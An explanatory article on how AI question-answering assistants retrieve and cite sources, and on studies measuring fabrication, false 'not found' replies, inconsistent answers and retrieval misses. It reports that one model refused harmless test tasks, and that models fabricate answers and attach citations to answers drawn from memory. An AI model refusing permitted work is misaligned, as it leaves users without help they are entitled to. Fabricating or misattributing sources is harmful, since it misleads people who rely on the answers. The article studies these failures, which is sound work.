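# Reliability of AI question-answering assistants: correct cited answers, fabrication and false "not found" replies

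## How an assistant turns a question into a cited answer

A question-answering assistant combines a language model with a search over documents or the web. When someone types a question, software looks for relevant text and the model writes an answer, usually with links to sources. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way when their search tools are on. Companies also run assistants over their own files, for instance with the plugin that OpenAI describes in *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested commercial assistants as whole systems, including the search and ranking that each company has built around its model, because users deal with more than the model.

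In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches text relevant to a question and gives it to the model before the model writes an answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a searchable index of Wikipedia to a language model with 400 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They pointed out that, with a model alone, people cannot easily revise what it has learned or find where a statement came from. With an index, people can read the stored pages and replace any that are out of date.

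Suppose an employee of Marlow Freight, an invented company, asks the company's assistant, "How many weeks of paid leave do I get if I adopt a child?" The answer, 14 weeks, is in Section 7.3 of the staff handbook.

### From the question to a handful of passages

People ask questions in full sentences, but search often works better with short phrases, so many assistants start by rewriting the question. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* gives the example of rewriting "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" as "primary office building height". A single question can also produce several queries. In Google's example, its Gemini model might answer a question about the Euro 2024 football final by searching once for the winner and once for the score. Rewriting a question involves interpreting it, and the interpretation can be wrong. If the Marlow question becomes "parental leave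 weeks", the search may return the maternity rules.

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the documents into passages, or "chunks". It does this because a whole handbook matches any one question about employment only weakly and takes up a lot of room in the model's input. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words with no overlap. By default, OpenAI uses chunks of 800 tokens (the words or parts of words that models process), and each chunk shares 400 tokens with the one before it. A sentence cut at the edge of one chunk therefore usually appears whole in the neighbouring one.

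The point at which a document is split into chunks can change the answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a company introduced an online booking platform. The sentence introducing it fell just outside the retrieved chunk, which referred to "this user-friendly platform", so the assistant replied that the platform was not specified.

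The search then matches the query against the passages, which it can do in two main ways. The first, keyword matching, compares their words. A simple measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. In practice, search engines more often use a weighted formula such as BM25, in which a rare word like "adopt" counts for more than a common one like "paid". Keyword matching is good at finding names, product codes and section numbers, but bad at synonyms. If the handbook uses the phrase "employees who become parents through placement", a search for the words "adopt a child" will not find it.

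The other way uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a specially trained model computes from a piece of text. Training adjusts that model until texts with related meanings get similar lists. It helps to picture each list as the coordinates of a point: every passage in the handbook has a position, the question gets a position too, and the search returns the passages that lie nearest. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

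cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a passage. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides out their lengths, so that only direction counts. A value near 1 means the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The software computes the passages' embeddings once, when it builds the index, so when a question arrives it only has to compute the question's embedding.

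OpenAI's guide compares keyword and embedding search on the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 0% on keywords and 65% on embeddings, while a sentence about eating a delicious moon cake scores 40% and 28%. Embeddings clearly do better here, but a passage can be close in meaning to a question without answering it. Marlow's rules on sick leave, for example, will be close to a question about adoption leave because both are about leave.

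Many systems run both searches and merge the two lists. OpenAI does this with reciprocal rank fusion, which scores a passage by its rank in each list, and developers can give one list more weight than the other. A reranker may then reorder the results. In the pipeline that Leung and colleagues built, a separate language model reorders the retrieved chunks based on the original question. This is slower than comparing precomputed embeddings, so the model reranks only passages the search has already retrieved.

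The system then keeps only the highest-ranked passages. OpenAI's retrieval service returns ten results unless the developer asks for more, up to a limit of 50. OpenAI's file search tool for building assistants passes on at most 20 chunks by default. Developers can also set a minimum score, though OpenAI warns that a high one may exclude useful passages. If the limit is 20 and section 7.3 ranks 21st, the model writes its answer without that section.

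### From the passages to an answer with citations

The surviving passages go into the context, the text the model receives as input when it answers. The context also includes the question, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions from the company. Lewis and colleagues gave their model the question with one passage at a time, then combined the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to passages the search had scored highly. Assistants today normally put all the passages into the context together.

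An assistant doesn't always need to search. According to Anthropic's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Projects*, a help page for its Claude assistant, Claude loads all of a project's documents into the context while they fit. When they approach the limit of what the model can take in at once, the software switches to searching and retrieves only the parts that look relevant. Anthropic says that quality stays the same. For the Marlow employee, though, section 7.3 is certain to be in the context only while the project is small. After a colleague uploads a few hundred more files, the section reaches the model only if the search finds it.

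The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, software picks one, and the process starts again with that token added to the text. In the notation of Lewis and colleagues, the probability of the next token is

pθ(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the question, z the retrieved text, y₁ to yᵢ₋₁ the tokens of the answer so far, and θ the model's parameters. Once the words "You can take" are on the page, "14" becomes very likely if section 7.3 is in the context. If it is not, some continuation still has to come next, and a number reads naturally there. No term in the formula stands for truth. Recent models often write out a stretch of reasoning before the answer, and in it they may compare passages or notice a gap, but that reasoning comes out token by token too.

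A model can generate citations in the same output as its answer. In rough outline, Anthropic's *Citations* first uses software to split each document into sentences. The model then writes its answer along with citation markers in a fixed format. Software turns each marker into a pointer to a place in a document and copies out the sentence there. Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid, so an employee who follows a link will find a real sentence in a real file. Citation support, meaning whether that sentence backs the claim, is a separate property and can fail in several ways even when every link works.

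AI companies differ in how much they show about their sources. Google links each citation to a specific part of the answer by giving the positions of that part's first and last characters. For web search, OpenAI keeps one list of the citations in the answer and another, usually longer, list of everything the model consulted. For uploaded files, according to OpenAI's *File search*, a developer receives references to the files but must request the retrieved passages separately. Without those passages, a company's staff can end up with, for example, a link to a 90-page handbook and no indication of which paragraph was used.

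### Searching more than once

Lewis and colleagues' design searched once per question, so it could not recover from a poor query. According to *ITER* (2026), a single search was typical of early RAG, and systems such as WebGPT and ReAct then let the model search repeatedly while working on a problem. The model generates a search request instead of part of the answer. Software runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another request.

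Most leading assistants can now search repeatedly while answering a question. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, documentation that covers its 2026 models, estimates one to three searches for a question about a single fact and ten or more for a comparison of several things. Developers can cap the number of searches. OpenAI's current guide, which focuses on GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a model that refines its searches as it reads.

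The models can also open the pages they find. A search result typically consists of a title, an address and a short excerpt, called a snippet, which may stop just before the useful part. *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes three tools that together imitate a person using a browser: one searches, one opens a full page, and one finds a particular phrase in it. OpenAI's web search has the same three actions. At Marlow, a search might return only the handbook's contents page, which lists "Family leave" but gives no figures. An assistant with all three tools can open the handbook and look for "adoption", which an assistant with only the snippet cannot do.

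More steps also create more places where text can be lost. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* notes that the tool does not support pages that JavaScript assembles in the browser, so the model may never receive a figure that a person sees on screen. Newer versions of Anthropic's search let Claude write code that filters the results before they enter the context. This saves tokens, but the filter may discard a passage the answer needs. A search can also fail, in which case Anthropic's software returns an error code. If the search runs properly but matches nothing, the software returns an empty list. Only the empty list is evidence that the information is missing, and it is weak evidence because another query might have matched.

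The one-search design is still available. Microsoft offers developers a fast mode that sends the user's question directly to the search tool and works from the top results without planning, and another mode in which the model manages the search as it goes. An employee who types a question into a chat window may not know which mode is running.

### Two stores of knowledge behind one answer

An assistant may answer a question with or without searching. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information and answers directly when it concerns established facts, basic science or mathematics. Those direct answers come from parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can state without retrieved text.

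A model still uses its parametric knowledge when a search runs. In the formula above, every token depends on both the retrieved text, z, and the parameters, θ. OpenAI describes uploaded files as a way to "augment the models' inherent knowledge", and the files do add to that knowledge rather than replace it. The training data of a model trained on a large part of the public web includes a great many leave policies, so the model could write a believable one for Marlow without opening a single document.

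If the model would have given 14 weeks without the retrieved text, the answer reads the same whether it came from that text or from memory. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) makes the general point that when memory and retrieved text agree, the output alone cannot show which one the model used. The citation does not settle the question, because a model that answers from memory can attach a passage that agrees with what it has written, as Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) explain in *Cited but Unused*.

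*Context or Knowledge* (2026) separates where an answer came from from whether the document supports it. The employee can check support by opening section 7.3 of the handbook. An ordinary user can't check where the answer came from, but this matters mostly later, for example when the handbook changes. If Marlow cuts adoption leave from 14 weeks to ten in January, an assistant that reads the handbook will answer ten, while one that draws on its parameters may still answer 14. In December both would have answered 14, so nobody could have told them apart.

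### Six outcomes for one question

The adoption question can end in six ways, but which of them are possible depends partly on Marlow's files. In one hypothetical version of the company, the assistant can search the full handbook. In the other, the personnel department never uploaded the chapter on family leave, and no other file gives the figure.

| What the assistant did | Answer available: section 7.3 is in the files | Answer not available: the chapter is missing |
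|---|---|---|
| Answered "14 weeks" and cited section 7.3 | Correct and supported | Cannot happen, as there is no section 7.3 to cite |
| Answered "14 weeks" and cited the section on sick leave | Correct with a wrong citation | Fabricated, even if 14 is the true figure |
| Answered "20 weeks" | Fabricated | Fabricated |
| Replied "The files do not give a figure for adoption leave" | False absence claim | Justified abstention |
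| Replied "I'm not allowed to advise on leave; please ask Personnel" | Policy refusal | Policy refusal |

Fabrication means presenting a false or baseless statement as fact; many studies call it hallucination. The word "baseless" covers the odd cell in the right-hand column, where the chapter is missing and the assistant still answers 14. The assistant has guessed correctly, but the employee has no good reason to rely on the number.

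Abstention is declining to answer because knowledge or evidence is lacking. The same sentence is a justified abstention at the Marlow whose files lack the figure and a false absence claim at the Marlow whose files contain it. The employee sees only the sentence, so cannot tell which it is. A more careful reply, "I searched the handbook and did not find a figure", would be true at both companies if the search had missed section 7.3, but it would still leave an answerable question unanswered where the handbook has the figure.

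A policy refusal does not depend on whether the assistant has evidence for an answer. Marlow's personnel department has told the assistant not to answer any questions about leave, so an employee who asks one cannot tell from the refusal whether the handbook covers it.

"Available" in the table refers to the files the assistant can search, not to the context. Section 7.3 can be in the files but miss the top 20, leaving the model without sufficient context, which roughly means text from which it could draw a definite answer. Availability can also differ between employees. OpenAI's company plugin retrieves only what the person asking has permission to see, so a manager and a new driver might ask the same assistant the same question and get replies based on different files. If the driver's account cannot open the family leave chapter, the assistant would be correct to reply "I found nothing in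 the documents you have access to" but wrong to reply "Marlow has no adoption leave".

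## Being right once and being right every time

The table of outcomes above describes a single reply, but several Marlow employees will eventually ask about adoption leave. If the assistant tells one of them 14 weeks and another 12, nobody can see the inconsistency by looking at either reply alone.

Average accuracy is the share of correct answers across all questions and attempts. Reliability means getting the same question right every time it comes up. A consistent assistant gives materially the same answer when a question is repeated, reworded or asked on a different day, whether or not that answer is true.

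### Two assistants with the same score

Suppose assistant A has a 95% chance of being right each time it answers any question, independently of its other answers, while assistant B is always right on 95% of questions and always wrong on the other 5%. A test that asks each question once will give them about the same score, because both are right 95% of the time on average.

The difference shows up when people ask again. The chance that A gets a question right ten times in a row is

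0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so after ten repetitions A has a perfect record on only about 60% of questions. After twenty, the figure is 36%. B's figure stays at 95% however many times anyone asks.

Most real assistants fall between A and B. If pᵢ is the chance of a correct answer to question i, average accuracy is the mean of the pᵢ, and the expected share of questions answered correctly k times in a row is the mean of pᵢᵏ. For a given average accuracy, that share is lowest when every question has the same chance of a correct answer, as with A, and highest when each question is either always or never answered correctly, as with B. An assistant that averages 95% could therefore answer anywhere from 60% to 95% of questions correctly ten times in a row.

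Someone who asks twenty different questions, once each, has no reason to prefer either assistant, because both have about a 36% chance of answering all twenty correctly. The choice matters when many people share an assistant. If twenty Marlow employees ask A about adoption leave, on average one gets a wrong answer, and that person may find out by talking to a colleague. If they ask B, either all twenty get the right answer or none does.

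This difference also matters for testing. If the personnel department asks B 100 questions once each, it will find every question that B gets wrong and can warn staff about them. If it tests A the same way, it will find about five errors, but when someone asks those five questions again, there is a 77% chance that A will answer them all correctly and the fault will seem to have gone away. Each of the other 95 questions is still as likely to get a wrong answer as before. A tester would have to ask the same question 59 times to have a 95% chance of catching an error that occurs one time in twenty.

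B's errors are harder for a user to notice. Suppose an old edition of the handbook, which gives ten weeks, is still in Marlow's files and always ranks above the current one. B replies "10 weeks" every time, with the same citation. People tend to take agreement as evidence, which is reasonable when the answers are independent. But these answers all come from the same outdated page, so repeating the question adds no evidence. Comparing repeated answers can therefore expose many of A's slips, but not an error that B makes every time.

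### What researchers found when they asked again

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested chatbots by asking them the same questions every day. It explains why in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, which cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for the AI summaries in its search engine. With that many users, even a rare error reaches a lot of people.

The first results are in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report covering 22 questions and ten weeks of daily testing. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff assessed the answers by hand against five criteria:

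- factuality: whether the claims are accurate and match the evidence
- transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty
- timeliness: whether the information is current
- consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same over time and across different wordings
- civic responsibility: whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

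A makes the kind of error described in the report's title, where an answer is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one model that "abandoned a coherent answer altogether". Overall the results were mixed. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims behind some of the more sensitive ones.

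Full Fact also found that some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and that several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A chatbot could make either mistake every day for ten weeks and still do well on consistency, which is a good reason to score the criteria separately.

Ten weeks is long enough to catch fairly rare errors. If a chatbot got a question wrong one time in twenty, 70 daily attempts would include at least one wrong answer about 97% of the time. But 22 questions, many of them about British public life, are too few to estimate how often chatbots make errors in general.

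*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used more questions and fewer repetitions, giving 544 prompts to 18 models six times each, without search or other tools. The prompts are meant to be easy for people. One is a picture of coffee mugs with the question of how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

From the six runs, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would get a prompt right four times out of four. If it was right c times in six, their estimate is

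C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(m, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from m. A single mistake in six runs cuts the estimate from 1 to 5/15, or one third.

The table below compares some of their results with the four-try figures that A's pattern would produce at the same average accuracy. Those figures are the one-try figure raised to the fourth power. With B's pattern, the one-try and four-try figures would be the same.

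| Model and reasoning effort | Right on one try | Right on all four tries | Four tries under A's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 90.7% | 81.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 93.4% | 91.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 68.7% | 52.6% | 22.3% |

All four rows are closer to B than to A. GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort fits B almost exactly, because it failed every time on nearly all the prompts it got wrong.

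Kelly and colleagues also set a stricter test. They grouped the prompts into 136 families, each made up of an original and three close variants. To pass a family, a model had to be right on four runs of each prompt, 16 in total. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the stricter test they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. If their errors had been independent, like A's, the average would have been about 60%. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest from prompts it sometimes got right.

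Small differences in average accuracy become large ones on this test. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try but 29.4 points behind over 16 tries. Part of that gap came from refusals, which the researchers counted as failures because the tasks were harmless. Without the refusals, Opus would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

These percentages probably understate how reliable the models are on everyday text questions. The test includes only prompts that at least one model in a trial panel had failed. More than half of the prompts include an image, and errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. But six runs will miss many rare errors. A model that gets a prompt wrong one time in twenty has a 74% chance of answering it correctly in all six runs.

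The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, has a broad test called CitizenQuery-UK, with more than 22,000 questions about public services, such as how to apply for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. Software generated the questions from the government website gov.uk, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the official text. The institute reports that it scored 11 models for factual accuracy, wordiness and how often they declined to answer. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which came out in 2024 and 2025, so newer models may well do better.

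The models were generally accurate, but all of them showed very high variance and a "long tail" of bad answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, wrongly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could lead a parent to pay for an unnecessary court case. Qwen3-32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant is available in Scotland.

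A long tail of bad answers across different questions could mean that a model sometimes gets those questions wrong or that it always does. If Llama gives its bad birth certificate answer one time in twenty, most parents who ask won't see it. If it gives that answer every time, they all will, and many may act on it. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports the institute's warning that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems, either because they miss the signs of an error or because they trust the system's judgement over their own. Getting the same answer again is unlikely to make them more suspicious.

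### Why the same words can get a different answer

The most familiar cause of variation is random sampling. Software usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose "14" has a probability of 0.9 and "12" a probability of 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the assistant writes "12" one time in ten. At 0.5 it does so about one time in 82, and at 0.1 almost never. Sampling also affects the queries of a model that runs its own searches, so one different word early on can bring back different passages.

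An answer's wording can change without changing its meaning. Fasolino's *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested this with 147 pairs of identical prompts, each with the same three retrieved passages, on a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to run on modest hardware, at a temperature of 0.1. The two answers matched word for word in 88.4% of pairs and differed in the other 17. Only one pair changed from correct to not correct, so one set had 115 correct answers and the other had 114. In 32 pairs, neither answer was correct.

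This evidence suggests that counting changes in wording greatly overstates how often the substance of an answer changes. But the test was narrow. It used one small model, 37 distinct questions, a low temperature and the same passages each time. Answers from a commercial assistant that runs a new search each time could vary far more.

Fasolino needed the comparison to find out whether an earlier result was noise. In that experiment, one set of answers was correct 115 times and another 102 times, although both were supposed to come from unaltered passages. In 14 of the 15 pairs that disagreed, the first set had the correct answer. Random variation should favor each set about equally often, so something else had to be causing the difference. The cause was a programming error that had put a false passage into the second set. A company that sees its assistant's scores fall after an update can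 use the same method by running the old version twice to see how much its answers vary, then comparing it with the new version.

Rounding differences can change an answer even when the software always picks the most likely token. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101.

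Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does billions of these calculations for each token. Companies process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. This usually makes no visible difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can swap them, and everything after that point may change. So an employee could get a different answer just because more people were using the service at the time.

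Changing search results are a more obvious cause, because web pages are added and removed and search engines reorder them. An August 2026 analysis by Full Fact lists mistakes that chatbots made about false claims before the charity had published its own articles on them. Once such an article is online, an assistant that finds it has better evidence than it had before.

The figure a chatbot gives can also depend on which page its search returns. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots, found that they relied heavily on English-language sources even for questions about news in other languages. Those sources may report different figures from the local ones, so a chatbot that finds the local report one day and an English page the next may give different answers to the same question.

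The same thing can happen inside a company. If section 7.3 ranks last of the 20 retrieved passages, one new file about leave can push it out. A changed answer is not always a fault, though, because a reliable assistant has to change its answer when the handbook changes.

### Changes in the wording, the user or the model

People rarely ask a question in exactly the same words. The test by Kelly and colleagues groups prompts into families of four that set the same task but rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture's layout. For the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families where a model failed at all, its failures were all on one prompt, and it got the other three right on all six runs. So a model's failure on one version was only a weak sign that it would fail on the others.

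Some variants were hard for almost every model. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed runs, against 11 for the other three prompts combined. The variants are not pure paraphrases, since the correct answer can change along with the details, but they do show that success on one question can guarantee little about a similar one.

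On other kinds of question, rewording hardly matters. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models with people, eight of nine models gave consistent answers to paraphrased questions about values 100% of the time. The ninth did so about 90% of the time, and people about 85%. The effect of changing the order of the options varied more between models. Reversing the order on a survey question about attention to politics moved one Mistral model's answers by about 10.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for people and 0.3 for an OpenAI model.

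Stable answers to questions about values don't guarantee stable answers about facts, especially when the assistant has to search and different wording can bring back different passages. Style instructions can also matter. Accuracy fell when the Open Data Institute's researchers told models to be more concise or gave them example answers to follow.

An assistant may also know something about the person asking, from earlier conversations or a profile. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency AI*, tested whether such information changes the facts an assistant gives. They asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeating each request 100 times with a description of a different invented person, including age, sex, education and occupation. They then compared embeddings of the answers, and the models' similarity scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match.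 Answers varied least on the leaders of the G7 countries and most on the job market.

These scores are hard to interpret. There are thousands of true facts about the job market, so two people can get quite different lists that are both free of errors. Random sampling would also produce some differences even if the description never changed. And embeddings measure factual differences only crudely. "Adoption leave is 14 weeks" and "adoption leave is 12 weeks" would probably get a high similarity score, though one of them is wrong. The study gives reason to suspect that a user's profile affects which facts a model selects, but it does not show that people with some profiles get more false answers than others.

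The right answer sometimes depends on who is asking. A pregnant woman in Scotland and one in England should get different replies about the Sure Start Maternity Grant. In another of the Open Data Institute's examples, Qwen3-32B gave a small charity the standard deadline for a Self Assessment tax return without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines which return it must file and when. Giving every charity this reply would be consistent, but it would lead some to file the wrong return.

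Finally, the model can change. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Companies can also change how much a model reasons before it answers. When the researchers lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's effort setting from highest to low, its accuracy on one try fell by about three points, but its score on the 16-run test fell from 92.4% to 74.3%.

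Updates often help. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the 16-run test, up from 49.7% for Fable 5.1. But an update can raise average accuracy and still introduce new errors. If it corrects the answers to 8% of Marlow's questions and breaks the answers to 3%, accuracy rises by five points, but some employees get a wrong answer to a question the assistant had always got right. Users of an assistant like B may have learned which questions are safe, so they are least likely to check for these errors. Marlow would need to repeat its tests after every update, including the questions the old version answered correctly.

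## Whether the search finds the answer

An assistant can give the same wrong answer every time because the passage with the right answer never reaches the model. Retrieval recall is the share of questions answered in the documents for which the search returns the passage with the answer. If the Marlow handbook answers 100 questions and the search returns the right passage for 88 of them, retrieval recall is 88%. For the other 12, the model can only guess, rely on what it learned in training or reply that it found nothing.

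### How a search misses text that exists

Sometimes the search can't find the answer because it has no access to the page. In a company, someone has to upload the file first. On the web, a crawler (a program that visits pages and copies them) has to reach the page. Site owners who don't want this usually ask crawlers to stay out by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the file, so some sites also block their requests.

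*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that roughly 75% of the news publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Their articles may still appear in AI search, because AI companies use different crawlers for different jobs. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that a quarter of the thousand most visited websites disallowed GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data. Only about 6% of websites disallowed the crawlers that fetch pages when someone asks ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity a question.

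Blocking also affects the quality of the sources an assistant can still read. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 16.9% of reputable news sites actively refused both of the Anthropic crawlers it tested, against 9.8% of misinformation sites. An assistant may still find a blocked article as a copy on another site. The Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* (2025) found that the tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles, and that several seemed to get around publishers' blocks.

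An assistant may also fail to search when it should. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) recounts that Wired asked several assistants about the United States' capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, after it had happened, and some gave wildly inaccurate answers. Models differ greatly in how often they search. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about government services in Canada, the United States and Australia. Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V3.2 on more than 99%. GPT-5.4 searched on 40% of questions about federal services and 93% of those about local ones, which its training data probably covered less well.

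When the model does search, its query may use the wrong words or the wrong date. A model whose training ended in 2025 might add "2025" to a query about who runs a company now. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents (models that run their own searches) that all used the same embedding model to find text. Missing evidence caused most of the errors in five of them, and the study attributes this to the agents' queries rather than the search software.

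A second query can make up for a poor first one. In tests by Liu and colleagues, giving models the results of a single search raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point over no search. Letting them search for up to three rounds raised it by ten points.

Splitting a document into passages can separate a rule from its exception. Suppose the software cuts Marlow's handbook here:

> Passage 1: "7.3 Adoption leave. An employee who adopts a child may take 14 weeks of leave on full pay."
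>
> Passage 2: "This applies only after 26 weeks of service. Anyone who joined more recently may take four weeks, unpaid."

A search for "adoption leave" finds the first passage. The second contains neither word, so it may rank too low to reach the model. A driver who joined last month would then get the answer "14 weeks on full pay", with a working link to those words. Nothing in the first passage suggests an exception, so even a careful model is unlikely to search for one. Overlapping passages help when the exception comes right after the rule, but not when it is 40 pages later in a chapter on probation.

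The right passage can also match the query but rank below the cut-off. A longer list of results helps only if the passage ranks just below that cut-off. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested how well agents could find the papers that had inspired a piece of research. In one example, a needed paper ranked below 100th in the original search, so even a list of 50 results, the most that OpenAI's retrieval service allows, would not have included it. A follow-up search with a different query found it. However, about half of the needed papers never appeared in any search an agent ran.

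In a web search, a page can appear in the results without the model opening it. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes a question whose correct answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid mosque. The results included three of the four pages that held the evidence, but the model instead opened a list of the world's largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque".

Models often rely on the short excerpts in the search results. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, on facts that had changed after its training. When it searched, it opened no page in 53.6% of cases. In August 2026 they asked it whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, a post Enrique Lores had taken over in March. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site.

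Luna still got 93.5% of direct questions right, so excerpts are often enough. But when Walters and colleagues gave Luna and six other model set-ups the same search results, answers based only on excerpts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The models chose when to open a page, so the difference may have another cause. A smaller experiment gives better evidence that reading the page helps. In it, gemma-4-31b endorsed an outdated sports claim in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself, and in none of the 50 when the researchers gave it the same page.

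Finally, the search may return a page on the right subject but with different details. If Marlow also has an Irish subsidiary whose handbook gives 24 weeks of adoption leave, the page with that figure will match the question just as well as section 7.3. The model may then accurately report 24 weeks, but from the wrong handbook.

### Questions that need several passages

A driver on probation asks, "If I adopt in March, how many weeks can I take, and at what pay?" To answer, the assistant may need the section on adoption, the one on probation and the pay table. If the search finds each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it finds all three is

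0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

With five passages, the chance of finding them all falls to 59%. To find all three passages 95% of the time, the search would have to find each one about 98.3% of the time. A system that does well on simple questions can therefore do much worse on questions that combine several rules.

In real searches, misses are rarely independent. The chance of finding all three passages stays at 90% if one badly chosen word makes the search miss them all together, and falls to 70% if the misses never coincide. The true figure lies between those limits.

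The success rates of the steps needed to retrieve a single passage also multiply. Suppose the page is in the index 98% of the time, the search returns it in 90% of those cases, and the model opens it in 95% of the cases that remain. The page then reaches the model 84% of the time. The steps don't have to be independent, because each percentage counts only cases where the earlier steps succeeded. The same method works for questions where one search depends on the result of another, such as finding out which depot handled a complaint and then who manages that depot.

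When a search misses one of three passages, the answer does not always have an obvious gap. The driver might get a clear answer about weeks and pay that leaves out the probation rule, and would have no way to tell that anything was missing.

### Six chatbots and two weeks of news

Suzgun and colleagues tested how well commercial chatbots find facts that are only hours old. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected articles from six regional BBC News services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 25 questions per service, or 2,100 in all. Each question asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and gave five options. Six chatbots answered every question with their own web search switched on, producing 12,600 answers.

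| Chatbot | All six services | US and Canada (English) | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

Four chatbots got more than 90% of same-day questions right. Gemini 3 Flash came first, but it had written the questions itself, and the researchers advise against reading much into gaps of about one point at the top. In 2022, other researchers introduced a similar but easier test with weekly questions, and the best systems got about 60% right.

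People don't usually give a chatbot five options to choose from. To see how much the options helped, the researchers asked one day's questions in April both with and without them. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 70% without them. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, whose figure excludes Hindi and French because of missing data, to about 22 points for GPT-4o mini. The graders marked replies such as "I could not find" as incorrect, so the errors include honest reports of a failed search as well as false answers.

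When search was turned off, the chatbots' accuracy on the US and Canada questions fell from between 89% and 97% to between 51% and 61%. Grok 4 lost the most, 46 points, and GPT-5 the least, 31. Random guessing would have scored 20%, so the chatbots were using background knowledge to pick likely options. A failed search therefore did not always lead to a wrong answer, and the searches probably missed the needed facts more often than the error counts suggest.

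Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The average score was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The models wrote fluent Hindi but often failed to find the Hindi report and answered from an English page on the same subject. For example, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, but GPT-5 answered 10%, citing an industry website that gave a different figure.

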